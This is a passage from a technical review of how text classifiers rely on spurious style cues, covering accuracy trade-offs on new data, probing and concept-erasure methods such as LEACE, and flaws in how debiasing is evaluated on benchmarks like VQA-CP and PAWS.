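| Debiased | 1 | 0 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Better training raises accuracy on both the benchmark and new data, while debiasing lowers benchmark accuracy and raises accuracy on new data. A plot of only ordinary models of varying quality would therefore show the two scores rising together, even though the stylistic cue points to the opposite label in the new data. The pattern depends on which models are plotted as well as on the data.

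### Falling lines, and why earlier studies missed them

A theorem by Teney and colleagues on noisier cues allows for OOD accuracy to fall as ID accuracy rises. They looked for this pattern in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the OOD test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues had already found an irregular relationship between ID and OOD accuracy on this dataset, with models at 95% ID accuracy scoring from about 50% to 95% on images from the new hospital.

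Teney and colleagues took ten pretrained networks and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes over the data. To cover a wider range of solutions, they also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. When they plotted each network separately, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy fell as in-distribution (ID) accuracy rose in nearly every case. The more varied classifiers made this trend obvious and showed that OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy, then peaked and fell as ID accuracy kept improving.

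They then made the pattern disappear by plotting only the ordinary models trained for all ten passes, with all ten networks on one plot. The result was a vertical line, as in an earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues. Fixing the length of training had removed much of the variation that revealed the trade-off, and differences between the networks hid the rest. Selecting models by ID score has a similar effect, because it discards those with lower ID and higher OOD accuracy.

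Teney and colleagues found falling patterns, to different extents, in four of five further datasets.

| Data | Type | OOD measure | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of scientific preprints | Text | Accuracy in another period | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Text | Worst-group accuracy | Trade-off after full fine-tuning, minimal when only a last layer is trained |
| Waterbirds | Images | Worst-group accuracy | Clear trade-off |
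| Yearbook portraits | Images | Accuracy in another period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Hospital records | Diagnosis and treatment codes | Accuracy in another period | Mostly rising |

Only two of these datasets contain text, and neither isolates style. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments can also improve just because a classifier labels more comments toxic. The abstracts are better evidence because the trade-off appeared both between methods and between stages of a single training run.

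Even when the line falls, developers can improve both ID and OOD accuracy. The best systems on Camelyon17 exceed the highest value of each in Teney and colleagues' plots because their developers built in extra knowledge of the task.

### Five patterns and what they imply for debiasing

Wenzel and colleagues described four patterns, and Teney and colleagues add a falling line, where accuracy on new data drops as benchmark accuracy rises. They associate rising lines with mild shifts in the data and flat lines with severe shifts, though they call this ordering informal.

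| Pattern | Likely cause | Implication for removing a style cue |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild, so what helps on ID data also helps on OOD data | Improving ID accuracy is a reasonable aim for this kind of new data, but the classifier may still rely on style |
| Vertical line | Several features fit the training data equally well, and only some of them transfer | A robust classifier need not lose ID accuracy, but ID scores cannot identify it |
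| Flat line with low OOD accuracy | The shift is so severe that almost nothing transfers | Removing style alone is unlikely to be enough |
| No trend | The training data do not settle which features to use, and training often ends in poor solutions | One debiased run that scores well is weak evidence, so developers should repeat the training |
| Falling line | Higher ID accuracy comes from features that mislead on OOD data | Debiasing will probably cost ID accuracy, and the developer must decide how much to give up |

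### Evidence from text

Teney and colleagues also see a clear inverse pattern in the language-inference results of *Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022). That study compared ordinary training of RoBERTa on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, with four alternatives: adding MNLI, adding copies with small word edits, using the learned-mixin method, and using AFLite to discard the easiest 90% of the data. Three of the ten OOD scores come from HANS, the word-overlap challenge set, and the next table separates them from the rest.

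| Training | ID accuracy | HANS average | Average of the other seven | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6 | 46.1 | 68.4 | 61.7 |
| MNLI added | 87.8 | 50.8 | 68.7 | 63.3 |
| Edited copies added | 87.2 | 50.7 | 68.5 | 63.1 |
| Learned-mixin | 81.8 | 51.2 | 68.6 | 63.4 |
| Easiest 90% discarded | 62.6 | 59.6 | 68.4 | 65.8 |

The overall average rises as ID accuracy falls, but nearly all of the increase comes from HANS. Discarding data lowered ID accuracy by 27 points without improving accuracy on the other seven tests. Two of the HANS scores for ordinary training are below 30%, although always answering "entailment" would give 50% on the full set. The scores therefore probably cover only the conflicting half and omit any losses on the aligned half. These results are good evidence of a trade-off for one known cue, but not for OOD accuracy in general.

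Discarding data lowered both ID and OOD accuracy on two other tasks, one involving question answering and the other images of digits. In question answering, ID accuracy fell from 63.8% to 49.6% and average OOD accuracy fell from 32.9% to 21.4%. Teney and colleagues attribute the different result for question answering to a milder distribution shift.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the broadest text comparison in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. They varied model size, training length, the amount of data and the number of adjustable parameters. For sentiment classifiers trained on Amazon reviews, accuracy on tweets, film reviews and deliberately difficult sentences rose linearly with accuracy on Amazon reviews. For language inference, they mostly found a V shape, in which OOD accuracy first fell and then rose as in-distribution accuracy improved. They suggest that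 mid-range models learn to rely on word overlap and better ones learn to ignore it. In the example they plot, however, OOD accuracy stays between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

Yuan and colleagues found that among models trained on Civil Comments, those that scored higher on that dataset tended to score lower on AdvCivil, a set of comments altered to fool classifiers. They suspect that the models relied increasingly on unreliable cues, but their other results suggest a simpler explanation, that the models differed in how readily they called comments toxic. One language model, T0-3B, scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B, given examples, scored 89.7% and 20.2%. We would expect these scores if T0-3B called almost everything toxic, LLaMA-7B called almost nothing toxic, and toxic comments were rare in Civil Comments and common in AdvCivil.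 A model that became more likely to call comments toxic would then score lower on Civil Comments and higher on AdvCivil, whether or not it used a misleading cue.

### Falling lines inside rising ones

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy can also score higher on an out-of-distribution test because the test leaves the unwanted cue unchanged. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift in the data reveals reliance on such a cue, and show that this positive correlation disappears when the conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show the correlation, so they judge those benchmarks unsuitable for testing this kind of robustness.

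Averaging can also hide a subset of new texts on which the model with higher ID accuracy does worse. In the three-feature example, suppose that 20% of new texts reverse the style cue and the rest resemble the training data. Moving from the debiased classifier to the well-trained one raises accuracy by 7.8 points on the 80% and lowers it by 26.2 points on the 20%, so overall accuracy still rises by one point. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard OOD tests for such subsets and found coherent ones, some containing more than half of the test, on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped rather than linear relation between accuracy on different subgroups when an unreliable cue is present.

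Label errors can cause models with higher benchmark accuracy to have lower accuracy on new data. Sanyal and colleagues coloured images of digits so that colour helped to predict the label, then weakened that link in the OOD test. When few labels were wrong, benchmark and OOD accuracy rose together despite the colour cue, but when many were wrong, OOD accuracy fell as benchmark accuracy rose. In a simulation, more training data made this problem worse. Even with correct labels, more text from the same source would contain the same link between style and label. Teney and colleagues make this argument about biased data in general.

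### Do larger language models narrow the trade-off?

Better pretraining has narrowed the gap between text classifiers' accuracy on benchmarks and on new data, but has not closed it. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* that models such as BERT lost much less accuracy on new data than older designs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 21 pretrained models on eight language tasks in *GLUE-X* and still found a significant drop in accuracy in every setting.

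In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, a larger fine-tuned model did better at language inference, especially on ANLI, a deliberately difficult test. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 90.6% on MNLI and 46.0% on ANLI, compared with 89.4% and 36.2% for a smaller one. GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted with a few examples rather than fine-tuned, scored 87.8% on Amazon reviews, about three points below the small fine-tuned classifier, but 77.2% on the difficult sentiment sentences, where the small classifier scored 47.4%. A prompted model has little chance to learn the cues of a particular training set. Yuan and colleagues warn that it may also have seen the test data during pretraining.

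More recent evidence is indirect. *ThinkBench* (2025) found that larger language models were both more accurate on reasoning questions and more robust when the questions were rewritten, but its rewrites do not reverse a style cue learned in training. In tests of style, larger models were not always more robust. The larger Llama 2 model had wider performance gaps than the smaller one on rewritten Yelp reviews, and attractive formatting misled even the stronger language-model judges. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen also warns against assuming that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

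### Choosing a model when the data will change

Every debiasing method has settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the number of training steps. Choosing them by ID accuracy can undo the debiasing. In the three-feature example, it means choosing the classifier with 91.9% ID and 57.9% OOD accuracy over the one with 84.1% on both. If ID accuracy falls steadily as the penalty gets stronger, it means choosing the weakest penalty available.

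Choosing by the OOD test score has the opposite problem, because the test then no longer measures performance on unseen data. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings that are all 70% accurate and reports the best score on a test of 700 examples. If the settings' errors were independent, chance alone would raise that score by about three points. Settings of one method tend to make similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller. Choosing this way can also favour a classifier that has reversed the cue.

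Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, therefore argue that a method is incomplete until its developers state how to choose its settings. Their testbed, DomainBed, compares three rules:

- Choosing by accuracy on held-out data from the training sources assumes that the new data will be similar.
- Leaving out each training source in turn, and choosing the settings that do best on the missing one, assumes that the new source will differ from the training sources much as they differ from one another.
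- Choosing on data from the test source gives an "oracle" result, which they don't accept as a valid benchmark. They allow each method only 20 such looks and forbid using them to decide when to stop training.

Like invariant risk minimisation, leaving out a source helps against a style cue only if the cue varies between sources.

With careful tuning, ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods on DomainBed's seven image datasets. This is weak evidence against debiasing, because only one of the datasets deliberately changes the link between a cue and the label. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual procedure also does not address information about the test data that pretrained weights may already contain, and that it measures success on a single test source.

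A separate out-of-distribution validation set avoids reusing the test set to choose models, but a narrow one can mislead. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) studied unfamiliar combinations of familiar attributes and held out one combination for validation. In-distribution accuracy was usually a better guide for choosing models than accuracy on that combination, but models chosen this way were still 9.26% less accurate on average than the best available.

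When a style cue is known, a developer can collect validation examples in which the cue agrees with the label and others in which it conflicts, keep them separate from the final test set, and weight them by the mix expected in use. In the three-feature example, the debiased classifier is the better choice when more than about 23% of new texts come from sources that reverse the cue. The developer should settle on an estimate of that share before seeing any test scores.

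## What internal representations show after debiasing

A debiased classifier that does better on new data may no longer detect the style cue, or it may still detect the cue but give it less weight. Researchers cannot tell which from accuracy, so they examine the classifier's internal representation of each text. Some also try to delete the cue from that representation.

### Probes and description length

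A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a text, such as its formality, from another model's representation of that text. They keep the other model fixed, so the probe can use only what the representation already contains.

High probe accuracy can be misleading, because a probe with enough training data can memorise. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained one probe to predict each word's part of speech and another to predict a tag assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary. The first probe reached 97.5% accuracy and the second reached 91.9%, although the random tags have nothing to do with language.

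Voita and Titov therefore measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels. Alice has the representations and the labels, and Bob has only the representations. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain after every block, so the total is

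L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1, given their representations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A label costs one bit if the probe gave it a probability of 50%, but only 0.014 bits at 99%. The total is small when a probe can learn the property from few examples. The real parts of speech took 96,000 bits and the random tags 515,000, a much clearer difference than the accuracies gave. Dividing the cost of sending every label without a model by L gives the compression, which is higher when the property is easier to extract.

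### Debiasing can make a cue easier to extract

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) applied this measure to BERT classifiers trained on MNLI. Its linear probes predicted whether every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. The last column of the table gives accuracy on the conflicting pairs in the word-overlap part of HANS, with the standard deviation over five runs. Debiased focal loss is example reweighting with the weight 1 − b_y raised to a power γ.

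| Training | Compression | Probe accuracy | Conflicting HANS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pretraining only | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9 ± 18.8% |
| Product of experts | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5 ± 5.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2 ± 14.2% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3 ± 4.8% |
| Debiased focal loss, trained jointly with the weak learner | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0 ± 5.8% |

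Every debiased classifier was more accurate than the ordinary one on the conflicting pairs, but overlap was also easier to extract from it. As compression rose from 3.2 to 4.9, the average number of bits needed to encode a label fell from 0.31 to 0.20. Strengthening the debiasing by increasing γ also increased compression. Debiased and ordinary classifiers mostly differed only slightly on nine probes for other linguistic properties, such as tense, so debiasing had not made everything easier to extract.

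The pattern has exceptions on SNLI, where two debiased classifiers had lower compression for overlap than the ordinary one (4.2 and 4.1, compared with 4.6) but still did better on HANS. Mendelson and Belinkov report that greater robustness correlated with higher compression across methods in six of seven comparisons, but each comparison has only six to eight models, and none of the correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence that debiasing can make a cue easier to extract is much stronger than the evidence that the most robust classifiers encode it most clearly.

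### Why a more robust classifier might encode the cue

A classifier may need to detect a cue in order to discount it. When a premise and hypothesis use the same words, the correct label depends on how the words are arranged. A classifier that detects such pairs can rely more on the arrangement, or at least predict "entailment" less readily. Mendelson and Belinkov do not test this mechanism, but they accept that extra information about a cue may help a classifier generalise.

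Joshi and colleagues offer a related explanation based on their distinction between irrelevant cues and cues that help determine the label. A classifier that handles "not good" correctly must represent the combination of the two words, and a probe can recover "not" from that representation. They tested this with artificial sequences in which the cue was the presence of the symbol 2. When the label depended on the symbol in combination with other symbols, the cue stayed easy to extract even after its correlation with the label disappeared. When the symbol was irrelevant, it became harder to extract as the correlation weakened.

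Their results on MNLI support this only in part. Balancing the training data left compression for word overlap almost unchanged (3.5 before and 3.6 after), but reduced it from 47.6 to 10.2 for an irrelevant "!!" they planted. Product of experts reduced compression for the "!!" only to 42.9, and debiased focal loss raised it to 48.5. Even an irrelevant cue can therefore remain almost intact after debiasing, and formality is similarly irrelevant to topic classification.

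A model can generalise better without the cue becoming more visible in its representations. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to place some examples close together and others far apart. From the examples that a weak model got confidently wrong, the method pulls together those that share a label but differ most in their representations. It also pushes apart examples with different labels that the weak model represents most similarly.

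| Training | Compression for overlap | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.29 | 61.2% | 84.2% |
| Reweighting | 3.68 | 66.2% | 82.6% |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 67.3% | 81.6% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.34 | 64.9% | 84.2% |
| Contrastive method | 2.79 | 68.3% | 84.2% |

Lyu and colleagues argue that the older methods lose in-distribution (ID) accuracy because they leave the cue in the representation and change only how the classifier responds to it. Their own results contradict this, since confidence regularisation had the highest compression and lost no accuracy on MNLI. The contrastive method also left much of the cue in place, as a probe could still detect overlap with 85.4% accuracy.

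### Erasing a cue from the representation

Two of the three main ways to remove a cue from a representation are adversarial removal and iterative null-space projection. Adversarial removal trains the network on the main task and penalises it when a probe detects the cue. Iterative null-space projection does not retrain the network. It trains a linear probe to detect the cue, projects out the direction that the probe uses, as Fein and colleagues did for length in reward models, and repeats until new probes fail.

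*LEACE* (2023) introduces a closed-form method that needs no trained probe. Its central theorem states that no linear classifier can predict a cue better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average representation is the same for every value of the cue. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the representation:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − average of x)

W rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, P picks out the part that correlates with the cue, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

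These methods can damage content because the directions for style and content may overlap. Suppose a beer review has a representation of two numbers,

h = C × (1, 0) + S × (0.6, 0.8) + noise

where C is 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, S is 1 for casual writing and −1 for formal, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Projecting out the style direction s = (0.6, 0.8) gives

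h − (s · h) s = C × (0.64, −0.48) + remaining noise

Debiasing has removed the style signal, but it has also shortened the content signal from a length of 1 to 0.8. A classifier can now reach 78.8% accuracy, compared with 84.1% if the style and content directions had been at right angles.

This assumes that the developer knows the style direction. If the developer estimates it from reviews in which style agrees with the label 90% of the time, the estimate will include content, because most of the casual reviews are favourable. The average casual review is then at (1.4, 0.8) and the average formal one at (−1.4, −0.8). Removing the line between them leaves a single number,

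0.50 × (C − 0.8 × S) + noise

After style is erased, the remaining number averages zero for both styles, so a linear probe cannot predict style from it. But the number still depends on style, with the sign reversed. A classifier that uses it gets 54% of aligned reviews and 81% of conflicting ones right, for an in-distribution accuracy of about 57%. Erasing style has removed most of the useful content signal, yet the classifier would look impressive on a challenge set made only of conflicting examples.

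The developer can avoid this by comparing casual and formal reviews with the same label, which recovers the direction (0.6, 0.8) exactly. This corresponds to the conditional penalty of Veitch and colleagues. Standard LEACE equalises the averages over all texts, which corresponds to their marginal penalty and is a poor choice when the label causes the style.

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) propose SPLICE, a projection that erases a cue while preserving the covariance between the representation and the task label. SPLICE can help when the classifier stays fixed or is refitted with regularisation. But they prove that if a developer refits a linear classifier without regularisation, every projection that removes the same directions leads to the same predictions, so a different projection would recover the lost content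 only if it removed different directions.

### How much erasure costs on real text

The LEACE paper erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and a measure of the gap between men and women in the share of professionals correctly identified fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% and the gap to 0.158. LEACE equalizes the average representations of men and women over all biographies, but this does not guarantee equal treatment within each profession, so a large gap can remain.

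Joshi and colleagues used null-space projection to remove cues from RoBERTa classifiers trained on balanced data. Removing the irrelevant "!!" hardly affected accuracy. Removing word overlap took about 300 steps and sharply reduced accuracy on the rarer kinds of examples, such as pairs with high overlap and no entailment. This fits their view that removing a cue also removes the combinations that depend on it.

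Erasure can also improve results on text. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove information about a document's language or source from the representations that a search system compares. The gain was larger when the main direction of variation explained more of the total variance (r = 0.79), and this direction tended to match the unwanted property. French and German documents form two clear clusters, so language is easy to isolate, but formality and dialect may be much less distinct.

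*CLEAR*, by Sun, Goldstein and Engelhard (2025), separates style from content without style labels, but its experiments use only images of digits, objects, faces and tissue, where style means properties such as colour or staining. The results do not show whether the method would work on writing, where the same word can carry both style and meaning.

### When removal fails

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that removal often fails because the probe learns the wrong features. They prove this for a case that should favour the probe, where the representation is fixed, content and cue occupy separate coordinates, and the cue's coordinates alone predict it perfectly. The proof assumes that training maximises the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. It also assumes that an ideal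 probe, one that uses only the cue's coordinates, would have a boundary whose nearest examples are ones where content predicts the cue.

Four texts show how this happens. Each has content as its first coordinate and style as its second. The casual texts are at (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and the formal ones are at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). A probe that uses only style separates the two groups perfectly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights content and style equally is no more accurate, but its margin is 1.41, so training produces that probe instead.

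Projecting out that probe's direction moves both aligned texts, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), to (0, 0), which destroys the difference in their content. The projection can also make a fair classifier unfair. Suppose a classifier uses only the first coordinate and labels positive numbers favourable. It correctly labels a casual rave at (1, 2) and a formal rave with the same content at (1, −2) as favourable. After the projection, the casual rave is at (−0.5, 0.5) and is labelled unfavourable, while the formal rave is at (1.5, −1.5) and is still labelled favourable.

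Kumar and colleagues looked for this effect in RoBERTa classifiers that they had trained not to use the cue. The training examples had only one value of the cue, for instance only pairs without negation. Null-space projection should have left these clean classifiers unchanged. On MNLI, with negation as the cue, it eventually reduced accuracy to chance at every nonzero correlation between cue and label. Stopping early would not necessarily help, because in a test on artificial text with sentence length as the cue, a classifier was more sensitive to length when its accuracy began to fall than before the projection.

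Adversarial removal has a different weakness. Kumar and colleagues prove, under similar assumptions, that two representations can make the probe equally inaccurate although one still contains the cue. If the one with the cue has a larger margin on the main task, training may choose it. For their experiments they define a spuriousness score,

score = |1 − A / A*|

where A is a classifier's accuracy on conflicting examples and A* is the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same examples. On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the score compared with ordinary training but left it well above zero. When they started from a clean classifier, adversarial training raised its score. In a test on tweets, where the task was sentiment and the attribute to remove was the author's race, it brought no significant improvement.

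The score can overstate reliance on a cue, because A also falls if removal damages content or changes the operating point. The evidence from artificial text is more direct, because the researchers changed the cue in each sentence and measured how the prediction changed. The theorems cover only linear layers on top of a fixed representation. Failures still occur in experiments that relax those assumptions, but this does not show that every adversarial method would fail. LEACE avoids the unreliable probe, but the beer example shows that it can still go wrong when the data are correlated.

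### Is an extractable cue a used cue?

In earlier work on adversarial removal, Elazar and Goldberg counted removal as a failure if a new probe could still recover the attribute. Kumar and colleagues object that a representation can contain information that the classifier never uses. On MultiNLI, their adversarial probe's accuracy fell only to about the level of agreement between negation and the label. If contradiction and negation agree in 80% of examples, a probe can still predict negation 80% of the time from a representation that contains only the correct label, so 80% accuracy is compatible with successful removal.

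It is safer to infer that a classifier does not use a cue when probes fail to predict it. If no probe of any kind could predict the cue better than chance, the classifier's output would be statistically independent of it. But researchers usually test only linear probes, and later layers of a network can combine information in non-linear ways. After LEACE, even a chance-level linear result means little on the data used to fit LEACE, because *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a fully fitted linear probe must score exactly at chance on that data.

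A causal intervention changes the cue and measures the effect on the output. Amnesic probing does this by erasing a property from the representation and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. They may get worse even if the model did not use the property, because erasing it can damage other information in the representation. Kumar and colleagues found that null-space projection lowered the accuracy of clean classifiers, which had not used the cue.

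Erasing a concept more precisely changes the conclusions about how a model uses it. In a repeat of an amnesic probing experiment on parts of speech in BERT, null-space projection removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11. In LLaMA 7B, erasing part-of-speech information at every layer with LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while an older method raised it to 3.24. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69, so editing the network does not by itself explain the increase. Relying on the older method would have led to a large overestimate of how much the model depends on parts of speech.

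*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the same kind of control to cues closer to those in MNLI. Erasing negation from layer 11 of BERT reduced the distance between closely matched sentences by about 10%, compared with 0.1% for random erasure of the same size. *MANCE* (2026), which develops non-linear erasure, measures both how much of the target property remains and how much another property is damaged. Its tests include pairs of chatbot responses, where safety is the property to erase and helpfulness the one to preserve.

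Another problem is that erasing formality yields a representation that may match no real text, since every text has some level of formality. The classifier's response to that representation is hard to interpret. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses LEACE only for disease detection, where a symptom can be absent. It does not apply LEACE to cues such as gender and occupation because, like formality, they have no "absent" state. Rewriting a formal review casually gives the classifier an input it could actually receive, provided that the rewrite keeps the meaning.

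## How to tell real robustness from a change in the test

A method can score well on a challenge set that reverses a known cue by using the cue in reverse. In the two-cue beer example, a program that labelled every formal review positive and every casual one negative would score 100% on a test made only of conflicting reviews and 10% on held-out training data. The classifier that follows content scores 80% on both, so anyone who saw only the challenge scores would rank it second. Real debiasing methods rarely reverse a cue completely, but some reverse it partly, and a score on reversed data can't show how much.

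### Guessing the opposite answer

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it, and usually picks an answer from a fixed list. The opening words of the question are often enough to guess the answer. Most questions that begin "Is there a" are answered "yes". The VQA-CP benchmark penalises models that rely on such patterns. Its designers sorted questions into 65 types by their first words, then split the data so that the common answers to each type differ between training and test. If "yes" is the usual answer to a type in training, "no" tends to be the usual answer in the test.

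Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, audited how researchers had used this benchmark. They present it as an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They found three bad practices:

- Most methods exploited the way the designers had built the split, and some used the question type directly.
- Almost all researchers chose their settings or stopping point on the OOD test set, because the benchmark has no official validation set.
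- Researchers usually measured ID accuracy after retraining the model on VQA v2, an older split in which opposite answers are about equally common. A method that works by reversing the usual answer has little to reverse there, so it seems to do little harm.

To show how much these practices could inflate a score, they tested some deliberately useless methods. One guesses at random, in proportion to how often each answer appeared in training for that type of question. Another inverts those frequencies, so that rare answers become likely. A third discards the highest-scoring answer from an ordinary trained model. They also tried a more serious method, which pairs each training question with the wrong image and penalises the model for still giving the correct answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with a published debiasing method in the last row.

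| Method | ID, all questions | OOD, all | OOD, yes/no | OOD, number | OOD, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 44.0 |
| Random guessing | 37.6 | 10.4 | 25.9 | 9.3 | 2.6 |
| Random guessing, inverted | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| Favourite answer discarded | 30.9 | 40.6 | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 |
| Wrong-image penalty, weight 5 | 59.3 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 24.3 | 46.0 |
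| Wrong-image penalty, weight 12 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 41.6 | 44.2 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | – | 52.0 | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 |

Inverted guessing uses neither the image nor most of the question, yet it beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. Discarding the top answer beat ordinary training across the whole out-of-distribution test, but it halved in-distribution accuracy.

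The wrong-image penalty shows how the three practices work together. A researcher who chose its weight by overall OOD accuracy would pick 12 over 5 and gain four points, all from yes/no and number questions. On the other questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work, accuracy falls from 46.0% to 44.2%, about the same as with ordinary training. ID accuracy is 10.5 points below that of ordinary training, but after retraining on VQA v2 the apparent loss is only 2.7 points. Weight 5 may have a small real benefit, since accuracy on the other questions rose by 2.0 points, although it fell by 2.3 points on ID questions of the same kind.

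The audit recommends testing one trained model, with the same settings, on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, and holding out 8,000 training questions for the in-distribution test. It also recommends judging methods on questions that are hard to guess. A style classifier with two labels has no such questions because, as with a yes/no question, there is only one alternative to the answer the cue suggests. Choosing that alternative is always a good strategy on a test that reverses the cue.

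### Duplicate questions and the decision threshold

Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains about 400,000 pairs of questions labelled duplicate or non-duplicate. Pairs that share most of their words are usually duplicates, and Utama and colleagues found that word overlap alone gives the right answer for almost 80% of the training pairs. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built a challenge set of pairs with nearly the same words in a different order, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York".

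Utama and colleagues trained BERT on QQP with three debiasing methods and reported accuracy separately for each label. The last column adds balanced accuracy on PAWS, the plain average of the accuracies on the two labels.

| Training | QQP, duplicates | QQP, non-duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates | PAWS, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 | 53.4 |
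| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 | 60.5 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 | 60.7 |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 | 55.4 |

Product of experts gained 40 points on the non-duplicates in PAWS and lost 26 on the duplicates, so balanced accuracy rose by only seven points. It also lost almost eight points on duplicates in QQP itself. Much of the gain on non-duplicates therefore came from answering "non-duplicate" more often.

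Plain accuracy would make the result look better than it is. Only 31.3% of the Quora pairs in PAWS are duplicates. With that mix, product of experts raises accuracy from about 37% to 56.5%. But a program that always answers "non-duplicate" would score 69%, more than any method in the table.

The seven-point rise in balanced accuracy doesn't prove that the classifier is better either, because balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold, the score above which the classifier answers "duplicate". Ordinary BERT answers "duplicate" for 97% of the duplicates and 90% of the non-duplicates, so its threshold is far too low for this test. If the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, the error rates put the centres of the curves 0.57 standard deviations apart for ordinary BERT and 0.55 apart for product of experts. On that assumption, debiasing didn't separate the classes any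 better, and raising ordinary BERT's threshold would have given it a balanced accuracy of about 61%.

Zhang and colleagues varied the threshold of a BERT trained on QQP and computed the area under its precision–recall curve, which is the share of true duplicates among the pairs the model calls duplicates, averaged over every level of strictness. BERT's area was 35.1%, while random guessing would give 31.3%, the share of duplicates in the data. Bell curves 0.57 apart would have given about 46%, so BERT separated the classes less well than its error rates imply. An area of 35.1% also means that no threshold could raise balanced accuracy above about 54%, so some of the rise to 60% probably came from better separation of the classes. However, this comparison uses BERT models trained by two different teams. A proper check would compute the area for the ordinary and the debiased model side by side.

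Threshold-free scores need care too, because their chance levels differ. *BERTScore* (2019) reports that classifiers trained on QQP did worse than random guessing on PAWS, measured by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 50%. This seems to conflict with the table above. The paper may have treated precision–recall areas as ROC areas, since 35.1% is above chance for precision–recall but below chance for ROC.

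Training on suitable examples helped much more clearly. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT's area rose from 35.1% to 83.1% and its accuracy on QQP stayed at 90.5%. The training and test pairs came from the same process, so BERT could have learned quirks of that process. Two of their other results make this less likely. A model that uses only words and neighbouring word pairs barely improved, from 27.1% to 27.3%, so the new pairs don't seem to contain an easy shortcut. Another network, DIIN, was tested on pairs made from Wikipedia, and its area rose from 46.0% to 70.5% when the Quora pairs were added to its training data. Adding Wikipedia pairs instead raised it to 92.9%, so about half of the benefit carried over to a new source.

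### How much can a new threshold achieve alone?

If much of a debiasing gain comes from moving the operating point, an ordinarily trained classifier should be able to match much of that gain with a new threshold. Seo and Han (2024) tested this in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*. They left trained classifiers unchanged and multiplied each class's score by a constant, which they chose using validation data with group labels.

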